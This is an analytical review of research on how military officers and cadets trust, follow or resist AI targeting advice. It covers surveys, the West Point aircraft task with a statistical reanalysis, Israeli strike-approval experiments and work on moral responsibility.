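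Officers trusted the AI most when a human shared control with it (0.68) and least when it was fully autonomous (0.59), especially if it carried out strikes. They also trusted it less when a human operated it manually than when control was shared, so more human control did not always increase their trust. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". An AI decision-support system with a human in the loop comes close to what these officers wanted, although the survey can't show how carefully they would review its output. Average trust was nearly the same with international rules (0.67) as with American ones (0.66), so having some regulation seems to have mattered more than who set it, although Lushenko emphasises international regulation.

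The officers' comments are more informative about ethical judgement than their ratings. One wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. In the earlier example of a city of 10,000 people, a system that was 95% accurate flagged almost three civilians for every fighter. The officer's standard would protect civilians only if it meant that more than 95% of the people flagged were fighters. Another officer would accept civilian casualties from a system "if it saves at least as many US soldiers". This allows up to one civilian casualty for each soldier saved, whereas the legal rule of proportionality sets no fixed ratio.

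The officers surveyed read about a ground, air or space technology that strikes targets, protects troops or gathers intelligence. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, while the article for the Modern War Institute describes the same survey as about partnership with machines on the battlefield. It is safer to treat the answers as attitudes to military AI in general, including weapons, than as attitudes to software that advises a commander.

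Lushenko also cites a 2025 survey by Miron and colleagues at the British Joint Services Command and Staff College as evidence that senior British officers weigh largely the same factors when they judge AI. But that study's title refers to human augmentation, the use of technology to enhance people's own abilities. Officers' views on an implant are weak evidence of their views on a targeting system, even if they may well want safety and oversight equally for both.

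### Support without trust

Officers can also support a technology they don't trust. Lushenko (2023) describes a simpler experiment at the same two colleges, also in October 2023, that measured trust and support separately. Four groups of officers each read about AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group read a baseline scenario without these details.

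Trust was lowest for strategic AI under machine oversight, at 18.8% below the baseline. With human oversight, trust in strategic AI was 10.5% below the baseline. Of the four types, officers most supported tactical AI under machine oversight, in which machines direct humans in combat, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, recorded with the philosophers Rob Sparrow and Adam Henschke, Lushenko explains this gap by saying that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because military leaders describe AI as a game changer.

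A more charitable explanation is that officers may support buying and testing a system because nobody yet knows whether to trust it, or because they think the United States has no choice if its rivals are adopting AI. In the same experiment, officers who felt this kind of pressure tended to trust AI more. The conjoint survey found that it made no difference which other country had the technology. But every description named some foreign adopter, so the survey could not compare these ratings with ratings of a technology that only the United States had.

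Whatever the reason, the gap between support and trust matters for officers who approve targets. They may be given a targeting system that they privately doubt but that their superiors expect them to use. A survey of attitudes cannot show whether an officer in that position would reject the targets the system nominates or approve them without voicing their doubts.

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if these contributed most to the mission. This is worrying in an approver, because an inaccurate system that helps the mission is the kind most in need of checking. *What is Human in Judgment*,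 the 2026 paper on the West Point experiment, is more reassuring about cadets. It cites Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) as evidence that military respondents can trust AI in theory and still be conservative about its proper use and oversight.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment at West Point in May 2025. They recruited from a compulsory international relations course, so the cadets came from every field of study. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny bonus in the course.

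The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed them three features to check: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with some features partly hidden. In the five harder rounds, one feature could be completely hidden, which made it impossible to be sure of the answer.

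After the cadet's first answer, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offered its own identification, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still undergoing them. But in roughly one round in nine, the cadet got no advice and no chance to revise. The researchers chose the advice at random from equal numbers of right and wrong versions, so it was as worthless as the advice in the drone and video experiments.

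The comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn, who had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Including a human analyst made it possible to compare AI advice with human advice, which the drone experiment could not do because all its advisers were machines. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. Young members of the public did so in 12.1% and 11.1%, respectively. The difference between AI and human advice is not statistically significant in either group, so much of what looks like automation bias in this task may be a general willingness to take advice.

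The cadets paid more attention than the public to what they were told about the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper does not explain the difference. The contrast between the two descriptions is therefore more useful than the exact rates.

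Kahn and colleagues take the contrast as a sign of calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible, because it is usually better than an untested one. But in this experiment both kinds of adviser were right equally often, so the cadets were responding to an assurance about reliability, not a real difference in accuracy. If a manufacturer or a superior officer exaggerated how well a targeting system had done in testing, the same habit would lead the cadets to trust it too much.

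### What the percentages measure

According to the paper, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it gives probabilities of 18.2% and 8.3%. The second pair is about twice the first because the two pairs have different denominators. The lower figures divide by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The higher figures count only rounds with wrong advice. If half the advice was wrong, the two agree:

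public: 0.5 × 18.2% = 9.1%

cadets: 0.5 × 8.3% ≈ 4.2%

The higher figures are the relevant ones for understanding what happens when a machine is wrong. The table below reconstructs the easier rounds with AI advice. The totals, the figures for wrong changes and the figures for right advice not followed come from Kahn and colleagues. The other figures assume that exactly half the advice was right.

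| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Advice was wrong | about 258 | about 796 |
| Changed to the wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Advice was right | about 258 | about 796 |
| Kept their first answer | 229 | 718 |
| Changed to the right answer | about 29 | about 78 |

Kahn and colleagues classify the 229 and 718 trials in the fifth row as algorithm aversion, meaning that participants rejected correct advice. That gives rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They also conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

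This conclusion almost certainly rests on a counting problem. According to the paper, the analysis kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. Advice that is right at random contradicts people half the time, however good they are at the task, so the filter should have removed about half of the trials. But the totals match the number of easier rounds with AI advice before any filtering. Half of the cadets' 2,360 trials were easier rounds, and about 44% of those had AI advice, which gives roughly 519 trials, close to the paper's 516. The public's total also matches.

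If so, people count as averse to algorithms even if they were right from the start, heard the AI agree, and kept their answer. The size of the figure also suggests this. Only half the advice was right, so the rate could not exceed 50%, and a rate of 45% would mean that people rejected about nine in ten pieces of good advice. The appendix does not include the breakdown of first answers that could settle the question. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

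The cadets' rate of aversion can be roughly corrected. They got 77% of the practice pictures right. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, their first answers were already right in about 199 of the 258 trials with good advice. That leaves 59 in which the advice could have helped, and the cadets took it in about 29 of them. They would then have refused good advice around 30 times, or in 6% of all the trials rather than 44%. The number would be higher if the time limit made their first answers worse. For the public, the same method implies that people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, which is hard to believe. The public's practice scores are probably a poor guide to their later answers, and their true rate of aversion remains unknown.

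An adviser that is right at random disagrees with people in about half of all trials, so the reconstruction implies that cadets changed their answers after roughly 49 of 258 disagreements (19%) and the public after roughly 221 of 796 (28%). The rate in the drone experiment was higher, at 58% to 67%. This fits the idea that people defer more when they feel unsure, since people identifying aircraft had several seconds and a guide to check against, while those in the drone task had only their memory.

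### Why the cadets followed less bad advice

The correction doesn't affect the difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice, because that difference doesn't depend on the aversion count. Kahn and colleagues estimated it with a logistic regression on 870 trials with wrong AI advice. The coefficient for being a cadet is −0.937 (standard error 0.371), so a cadet's odds of following the advice were e^−0.937, or about 0.39, times those of a member of the public. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is about 0.19 to 0.81. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain, partly because the cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times in total.

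It is harder to say why the cadets followed less bad advice than the public. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI may be responsible, but concede that they cannot prove it. Skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation. During practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is barely better than chance. People who can tell wing shapes apart need advice less and have more reason to trust their own judgement when the AI contradicts them. That skill could lead them to follow less bad advice even if they understood AI no better than the public.

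The difference remains after the regression controls for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude test of skill. Someone with a true accuracy of 77% would get three or fewer right about a third of the time, so adjusting for the score removes only part of the difference in ability. Motivation may also have differed. The cadets received the survey from their course director and the task was close to their future profession, and some of the public may have made less effort.

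Comparing the two groups is also difficult because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aeroplane does not depend on technological knowledge, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. The first point is sound, but the experiment also measures how people respond to something labelled "AI", and the meaning of that label may have changed. Kahn and colleagues also attribute some of the cadets' higher scores for knowledge and experience of AI to greater exposure since 2022. In addition, the cadets were all at one American academy and 72% were men, while the public came from nine countries and 43% were men.

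Above all, West Point selects its students, and the experiment did not test them before their training. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence. In that article, Horowitz says more cautiously that such training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". To find out whether the training works, researchers would have to train one randomly chosen group of cadets first and compare their test results with those of cadets not yet trained. The answer matters to armed forces because many proposed rules on AI depend on training the people who use it.

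There is some reason to think that a little training could make things worse. In their study of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn compared people's behaviour in the aircraft task with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background were slightly averse to algorithms. Those with a little more were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If background causes the pattern, a short introductory course could lead an officer who distrusts AI to trust it too much.

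That assumption is still very uncertain, because people with more background in AI also differ in other ways that might affect their answers. There is also little evidence about real experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 adults answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets are further along the curve, towards calibrated trust, but their regression doesn't support this. In the combined sample, background in AI had no detectable effect on following wrong advice (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116), although a single linear term could miss an effect that rises and then levels off.

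General attitudes to AI predicted no better, with a coefficient of 0.071 and the same standard error. Cadets and the public had almost the same average on this index of trust, 0.61 and 0.59, yet they behaved differently. They did differ on whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Among the public, those who thought so outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. This belief may matter more than whether someone finds AI exciting or sinister, and in the drone experiment people who thought the robot more intelligent deferred to it more. But the index combines all of these attitudes, so the regression cannot isolate this belief's effect.

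### From aircraft to ethical judgement

Recognising an aircraft is part of a commander's ethical responsibility, because the duty to verify a target requires it. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 faced a similar question under similar time pressure, and their system misidentified the aircraft. The West Point result suggests that some future officers in that position would more often keep a correct identification, at least when they could check it themselves.

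That condition excludes many targeting decisions. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their analysis of automation bias because participants could not verify the answer, which is a reasonable way to identify a clear mistake. But an approver who sees a roof through a drone's camera, or a score based on phone records, often cannot verify the answer either. The paper's summary tables combine the easier and harder rounds, and people changed their answers considerably more often in those tables than in the reconstructed counts for the easier rounds alone. People therefore probably relied on the advice more when they could not check it.

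The adviser's accuracy was also unrealistic, because an army would not knowingly field a targeting system that is right half the time. With one that is right 95% of the time, officers would have far fewer errors to catch, but they might catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiment tested only errors of commission, because nobody had to notice an aircraft that the AI had failed to report.

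The task also left out most of what makes a strike ethically difficult. Every aircraft was military, so a mistake could mean attacking one's own side or sparing an enemy, but not killing a civilian. Participants therefore never had to weigh bystanders' lives against a military gain. They had to label each aircraft "friendly" or "enemy", with no option to wait or ask for another look, and did not decide whether to fire. Israeli experiments in which military personnel approved or rejected simulated strikes come closer to the decision to strike.

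The officers Lushenko studied did weigh civilian deaths, but they were judging an imaginary technology, and they read in its description how many civilians the AI would kill and how many soldiers it would save. An officer approving a real strike has only an estimate of collateral damage, possibly from the same software that nominated the target, and must decide how far to believe it before weighing the lives at stake. An officer could sincerely reject any technology that kills hundreds of civilians and still approve a strike that kills that many if the estimate is too low.

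## Israeli military personnel approving strikes on a replica system

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether a particular strike should go ahead with civilians nearby. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI decision-support system, especially if the strike was likely to harm many civilians. The West Point cadets and the senior officers did not face this decision, since the cadets identified aircraft and the officers rated technologies they had only read about.

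This is some of the most direct evidence against the prediction that people will approve whatever a targeting system nominates. The researchers call the pattern algorithm aversion, a term that implies a mistake, but a difference in approvals is not enough to show that anyone made one.

### The two experiments

The team replicated the interface and functions of an AI system that a military uses for targeting, according to the abstract reprinted in security technologist Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants assessed intelligence about a target in a simulated scenario and decided whether to approve the strike. Some received the intelligence from the AI system and others from human intelligence officers, and the expected collateral damage varied between strikes.

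The researchers considered two possible outcomes on their project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. Participants might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human assessments because AI has limitations and leaves gaps in accountability. The first experiment supported the view that participants would prefer human assessments.

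The second experiment made the same comparison but gave participants more information. According to a reader's summary of the paper, posted under Schneier's article, each strike scenario now came with three points of source data. This is a simple form of explainable AI, which shows users what an output is based on. The preference for human officers shrank, but the researchers describe the change differently. The abstract says that explainable features reduce the aversion, while Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detail "eliminated the gap between the groups".

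The weaker wording is safer, because a study can fail to detect a gap that still exists. Suppose the 2,015 participants were split evenly between the experiments and the two sources, which gives about 504 people per group, and each made one decision. If about half of them approved the strike, the standard error of the gap between two groups would be:

√(0.25 / 504 + 0.25 / 504) ≈ 0.031

If the estimated gap were zero, its 95% confidence interval would then run from about −6 to +6 percentage points. Collecting several decisions from each person would narrow that interval. Showing that the source data had reduced the gap is harder, because it requires comparing two uncertain estimates. On the same assumptions, the estimated gap would have to shrink by about 9 points for the reduction to be statistically significant.

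If everyone in the second experiment saw the source data, as the reader's summary suggests, this comparison is also between two separate groups of recruits, and any other difference between the experiments could have contributed to the change. A better test would randomly assign participants within one experiment to see the data or not. Shereshevsky himself describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

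### Aversion or caution

Much of the disagreement over the label "algorithmic aversion" comes from its definition. Shereshevsky uses it for people's frequent reluctance to rely on machines in high-risk settings, which his participants clearly showed. The stricter definition also requires the machine to be at least as reliable as the alternative, so researchers need to know how often the AI and the human officers are right. Accuracy could be measured in the aircraft task because it had correct answers, but it can't be measured from the approval rate for simulated strikes, which had no correct answers to compare with.

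The gap was larger when more civilians were at risk. An emotional reaction to AI could explain this, but so could a belief that the machine was somewhat less reliable.

Suppose an approver believes that a target is what the report says it is with probability p. Let M be the value of hitting a genuine target, H the expected harm to bystanders, and W the additional wrong of attacking a target that turns out to be civilian. The strike seems worthwhile only if:

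p × M > H + (1 − p) × W

which is the same as:

p > (H + W) / (M + W)

The formula roughly describes how someone might weigh the risks, although proportionality and distinction are not calculated this way. If M is 10 and W is 5, in arbitrary units, the approver needs to be only 40% sure of the target when H is 1, but about 87% sure when H is 8. An approver who thinks human officers are right 90% of the time and the AI 80% of the time will approve both sources' strikes when civilian harm is low, but only the human officers' strikes when it is high. Their opinion of the AI is the same in both cases, but the ten-point difference in reliability affects the decision only when the threshold falls between 80% and 90%.

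Whether the participants were too reluctant, not reluctant enough or right depends on how accurate the AI actually is. An approver who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time makes no error if that estimate is correct. If the AI is actually as accurate as the human officers, the approver is refusing strikes that they would approve from an equally good source. If it is right only 60% of the time, the approver trusts it too much, even though they approve fewer of its strikes than of the officers'.

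Approvers may also reasonably prefer a human source for reasons that have little to do with its average accuracy. They can ask an officer how sure they are, what they left out, and whether anyone disagreed. An officer who knows they may have to answer for a false report has a reason to check it. Participants could have brought these expectations from real service into the simulation, even if nobody in the scenario was available to answer questions.

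Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes between believing that an algorithm is less able and simply disliking the choice of one. Antoniou studied answers to economic questions, but researchers could test the same distinction with strikes by telling participants that the AI and the human officers had equally good records on similar targets. If the gap disappeared, beliefs about reliability would probably explain it. If it remained, and participants believed what they were told, dislike would be a better explanation.

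Experts' caution can be a mistake. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make numerical estimates and forecasts that the researchers could score. Lay people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Military personnel may discount a good targeting system in the same way. But this evidence comes from tasks such as forecasting the popularity of songs, where following bad advice makes a professional less accurate but does not lead to deaths.

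Shereshevsky also reports finding no evidence of automation bias. That is fair if automation bias means deferring more to a machine than to a person. It is too strong if the term means following a machine more than its reliability warrants, because participants could trust both the officers and the AI too much. For example, if participants approved 85% of the strikes nominated by human officers and 75% of those nominated by the AI, the comparison would show aversion to the AI. But if only half of the AI's nominations were sound, at least a third of the AI-nominated strikes they approved would be wrong.

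The comparison of sources also does not test errors of omission, because an approver can be suspicious of what the AI nominates and still assume that anything it does not nominate needs no attention.

### What the source data may have done

The second experiment suggests that explanations make people more willing to act on an AI's intelligence, relative to a human's. Whether this is good depends on which strikes they approve as a result and why the gap between the two sources closed. Participants may have approved more strikes based on the AI's intelligence, or the details may have made them more critical of the human officers' intelligence. In the second case, participants would have improved their scrutiny for reasons that had little to do with trust in AI.

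The approver in the earlier calculation shows how source data could close the gap without changing anyone's attitude to machines. They begin 90% sure of a human officer's target, which is odds of 9 to 1, and 80% sure of the AI's, which is 4 to 1. Then they see source data that they consider five times as likely if the target is genuine as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies both odds by five:

human officer: 9 × 5 = 45 to 1, or about 98%

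AI system: 4 × 5 = 20 to 1, or about 95%

Both figures now exceed the 87% that the approver requires when civilian harm is high, so the approver authorizes both strikes. The source of the intelligence matters less because the approver has seen some of the evidence firsthand.

However, if the AI used those same data to nominate the target, its 80% figure already includes them, and the approver has counted the evidence twice. The approver should become more confident only if the data reveal something new, for example that the system relied on a recent, relevant sighting rather than the old phone record they had feared. If the data expose a weak case, they should become less confident.

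In the fictional case of Christo, an explanation could truthfully list his phone calls, his trips past the base and his Facebook connections but omit that nobody had checked the translation. An explanation that lists only the evidence for a nomination may make approvers more confident without helping them find its mistakes.

Approval rates cannot distinguish these effects. In the invented example below, half of all nominations are sound, and both kinds of explanation raise the approval rate from 50% to 55%.

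| | Sound nominations approved | Unsound nominations approved | All nominations approved | Approved strikes that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source data | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Source data that improve judgement | 80% | 30% | 55% | 73% |
| Source data that merely persuade | 65% | 45% | 55% | 59% |

To tell the last two rows apart, researchers would have to include nominations they knew to be wrong. They could use past intelligence cases in which the facts later became clear, or invent a case and plant a flaw in the source data, such as two people sharing a phone. A useful explanation would lower approval of the flawed nominations. This would still test only the factual part of the decision.

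Other research supports both the hopeful and the worrying interpretation. *Do People Like Algorithms* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023) found that people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm when they knew nothing about either, but shifted strongly towards the algorithm when given a very brief account of the data behind it. Sunstein and Reisch call their findings highly preliminary, and the choices did not involve strikes. Still, the size of the shift suggests that explanations can persuade people even when, as here, they give little indication of how often the algorithm is right.

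By contrast, Hood (2023), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, measured accuracy, which approval rates do not capture. Experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations. Yet these self-rated experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms, so better performance does not necessarily come with greater willingness to use AI. Hood also found that self-rated non-experts accepted recommendations significantly more often when the agent presented them differently each time, which suggests that presentation alone can increase acceptance.

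The title of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that explanations may also help people reject bad advice. In targeting, this should depend on whether the explanation makes the advice easier to check. A link to the original recording and a note that the translation is uncertain would give an approver something to check, whereas a confidence score and three supporting facts mostly give them a reason to agree.

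According to the *Black Box Warfare* abstract, explainable features promote "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. If participants examined the evidence more carefully, that supports the hopeful interpretation. But more careful evaluation doesn't guarantee better decisions, and careful thought about a one-sided selection of evidence may only strengthen a wrong conclusion.

### Vengefulness, politics and the decision to strike

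According to the reader's summary under Schneier's article, approval was also higher among men, political conservatives, and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. Participants' technological literacy was correlated with how certain they were about their decisions. These findings are all correlations, because researchers cannot randomly assign a trait such as vengefulness the way they can assign a source of intelligence. Vengeful participants may also differ from others in age, combat experience or personal loss.

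The link with vengefulness is still troubling because it could affect how people value civilian lives even when they agree about the facts. In the earlier calculation, an approver who counted civilian harm in full needed to be 87% sure of the target and refused the AI's strike. If anger made them count that harm at half its value, H would fall from 8 to 4 and the required certainty would fall to 60%. They would then approve the strike, despite believing as before that the AI was right 80% of the time. In an experiment, they would seem less averse to algorithms than their colleagues, when in fact they judged the AI the same way and cared less about civilians.

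A force should therefore not treat a high approval rate for AI-nominated strikes as a sign that its officers have learned to trust the system appropriately. Explanations are also unlikely to fix the problem, because it concerns the approver's values, and source data can correct only their view of the facts.

The political difference probably isn't specific to AI. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes separate experimental surveys by Julia Elad-Strenger, Daniel Statman and Thomas Kessler. The researchers examined whether people on the right tolerate more civilian deaths than people on the left across varied situations, independently of whether they think the war is justified. If political views shape that tolerance, they will affect strike approvals whether a person or a machine supplies the intelligence.

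### Why Gaza might look different

*Black Box Warfare* itself mentions reports that operators in Gaza approved Lavender's nominations in as little as 20 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with strong aversion to algorithms. Another reader of Schneier's article raises this objection and wonders whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

Participants may have judged simulated strikes differently from real ones. Nobody dies in a simulated strike, and refusing one leaves no soldier in danger, so refusing is easier than it would be in war. That should lower approvals for both intelligence sources and would not by itself create a gap between them. But participants may also have known that suspicion of AI looks responsible, and this could have made them more skeptical of the AI's intelligence than they would be on duty.

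Working conditions probably matter more. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the reported checks of under a minute to a likely mixture of automation bias, fatigue, and pressure to produce and approve large numbers of targets. A survey can detect a preference between sources, but it doesn't reproduce a queue of several hundred nominations or a superior's pressure to clear it. An officer who distrusts an AI system may still approve its nominations quickly if the job requires it. American officers likewise said they supported some military AI that they did not trust.

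The Israeli experiments therefore don't establish that personnel reviewed strikes in Gaza carefully, though rapid approval there could have causes other than trust in AI. Researchers could test the effect of pressure by giving participants on the replica system a long series of strikes, a deadline and a commander who wants results. If participants stopped treating human and AI intelligence differently and approved more strikes under those conditions, pressure would explain the reports of rapid approval better than a general trust in machines.

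The reports are disputed. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* gives the Israeli military's position that trained people make the decisions, but Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) finds the competing accounts at least partly compatible, since both include a person who approves the target. The accounts differ on how much analysis follows the machine's initial assessment. The experiments cannot resolve this because they measured how people judged the intelligence they were given, not how much checking an army had done beforehand.

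Aversion to algorithms might also have failed to restrain anyone in Gaza because commanders may not have known which intelligence came from AI. Participants in the experiments could tell whether their intelligence came from an AI system or from human officers. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. A commander who is wary of AI can discount its contribution to such a report only if they ask where the claim came from and someone further down the chain still knows.

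## Responsibility, guilt and moral skill when AI shares the decision

AI advice can affect the person who approves a strike even when they would have made the same decision without it. They may feel less responsible for the deaths, carry less guilt afterwards, or lose the ability to judge such cases alone after years of approving what software proposes. An experiment on military cadets supports the effect on responsibility, but there is much less evidence for the other two.

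### Cadets who felt less responsible

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked cadets to play drone operators on a battlefield and decide whether to launch an attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. One of the three kinds of trial posed a moral problem. The trials came in three blocks: one without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

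In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced what the cadets decided. They also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either the aggressive or the conservative AI. Sharing the decision therefore seems to be enough to reduce their sense of responsibility, since wanting an excuse for killing could explain the effect only with the aggressive AI.

The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, outside events. Researchers can measure this explicitly, by asking people about it, or implicitly, by inferring it from something they aren't trying to report. A common implicit measure is temporal binding, the tendency to perceive the delay between an action and its result as shorter when the action was voluntary. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, for example, officer cadets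 pressed a key to obey or refuse an order to give someone an electric shock, heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimated the delay. A shorter estimate indicates a stronger sense of agency.

In the drone task, the cadets' implicit sense of agency rose in morally difficult situations, but the responsibility they reported fell when they had AI support. This is hard to explain with the simple theory that AI turns people into bystanders, because both should then fall. The two results may not conflict, since the first is about the type of situation and the second is about the presence of AI. A cadet can be more involved when lives are at stake and still say that the machine shares the responsibility.

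The implicit result may not apply to a commander. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people have no instinctive sense of agency over the outcomes of commands they give to a computer. Approving a strike on a screen may be closer to giving such a command than to firing a weapon.

Salatino's team compared AI support with no support, so their results cannot show whether a human adviser would have reduced responsibility just as much. *Robots in the moral loop* did include human advisers. About half of the cadets moved towards the option with the greater overall benefit after their adviser recommended it, whether the adviser was a robot or a person. Most of those cadets moved again when they were urged to put civilian protection first. Advice can therefore shift value judgements as well as factual ones.

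### Moral buffers

An older theory predicts the drop in reported responsibility. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. The idea is related to the psychologist Albert Bandura's concept of moral disengagement, in which people suspend their self-censure in order to do something reprehensible. A moral buffer is an object or process, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that makes this easier, even if the user doesn't intend or notice it.

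Part of the buffer comes from distance. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. When they could see that person, 70% refused to continue, compared with 35% when the person was out of sight. The other part comes from authority, because people may treat the computer as the decision-maker. Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation, but if it is usually right, overworked doctors may start following it by default and tell themselves that the computer chose to end life support.

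Commanders ordered bombardments they would never see long before AI, so the distance is not new to them. AI mainly adds the second part of the moral buffer, a recommendation that seems to come from an authority. Cummings argued for the buffer from related research and did not measure it. The cadets' answers fit the theory, but the cadets may simply have been reporting that the AI did contribute to the decision.

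People seem to check more carefully when they feel responsible. Cummings describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people flying a simulated aircraft made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they had to justify their strategies and results than people who did not.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how much choice people need to feel responsible. Its 274 online participants oversaw an autonomous delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the final emergency, every action led to a crash, so all participants had a failure they could feel responsible for.

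People with one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action did not clearly shift responsibility to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility stayed the same. According to the paper's abstract, so did ratings of the AI's responsibility, but the paper's tests show a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

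The group with only one action was in much the same position as an officer who can only approve or reject a target nomination. They rejected the action in 22 of 700 decisions (about 3%). But rejecting it could not save the drone, whereas an officer who refuses a strike can save lives. The officer therefore has a real choice, at least if their superiors will tolerate a refusal.

The finding that two options are enough is a reason for caution, because a menu of options might preserve an officer's feeling of responsibility while steering them away from the question of whether to attack at all. All three options in Palantir's demonstration, for example, were ways of attacking the same target. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

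### Feeling responsible and being responsible

A commander's feelings of guilt or responsibility, however strong or weak, do not determine whether they are morally or legally responsible. On the account that Faas and colleagues use, a person is morally responsible for a bad outcome only if they helped to cause it and understood enough about the situation. Legal responsibility depends on separate tests, such as what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the available information.

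Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine contributes to harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. The concern applies most naturally to autonomous weapons, because with a decision-support system a person approves the attack. But moral responsibility requires both control and knowledge, and even with such a system these can lie with different people. In the fictional case of Christo, the commander caused the strike without knowing that nobody had checked the translation. The person who set the threshold at seven could have known that it would misclassify some civilians, but did not choose this target.

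Ignorance does not always excuse a commander, because they could have asked where the claim came from. They have a stronger excuse if the system hid the source or the deadline left no time to ask. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that responsibility belongs to the people who delegate to a system and design it, never to the system. This leaves open how to divide the blame among a commander, an analyst and an engineer.

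Dobos and colleagues also describe the worry that soldiers who can blame their technology will take less care. Other people may not accept that excuse. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which people blamed a human-robot team about as much as an all-human team. They also attributed moral responsibility to AI-driven systems, which many philosophers consider a mistake.

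Advice from an AI seems to relieve the decision-maker of slightly less responsibility than advice from a person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) measured how far observers shifted responsibility to an adviser when someone followed selfish advice. The average score was 37.8 for human advisers and 35.7 for AI. The difference is tiny, and the study did not involve military decisions.

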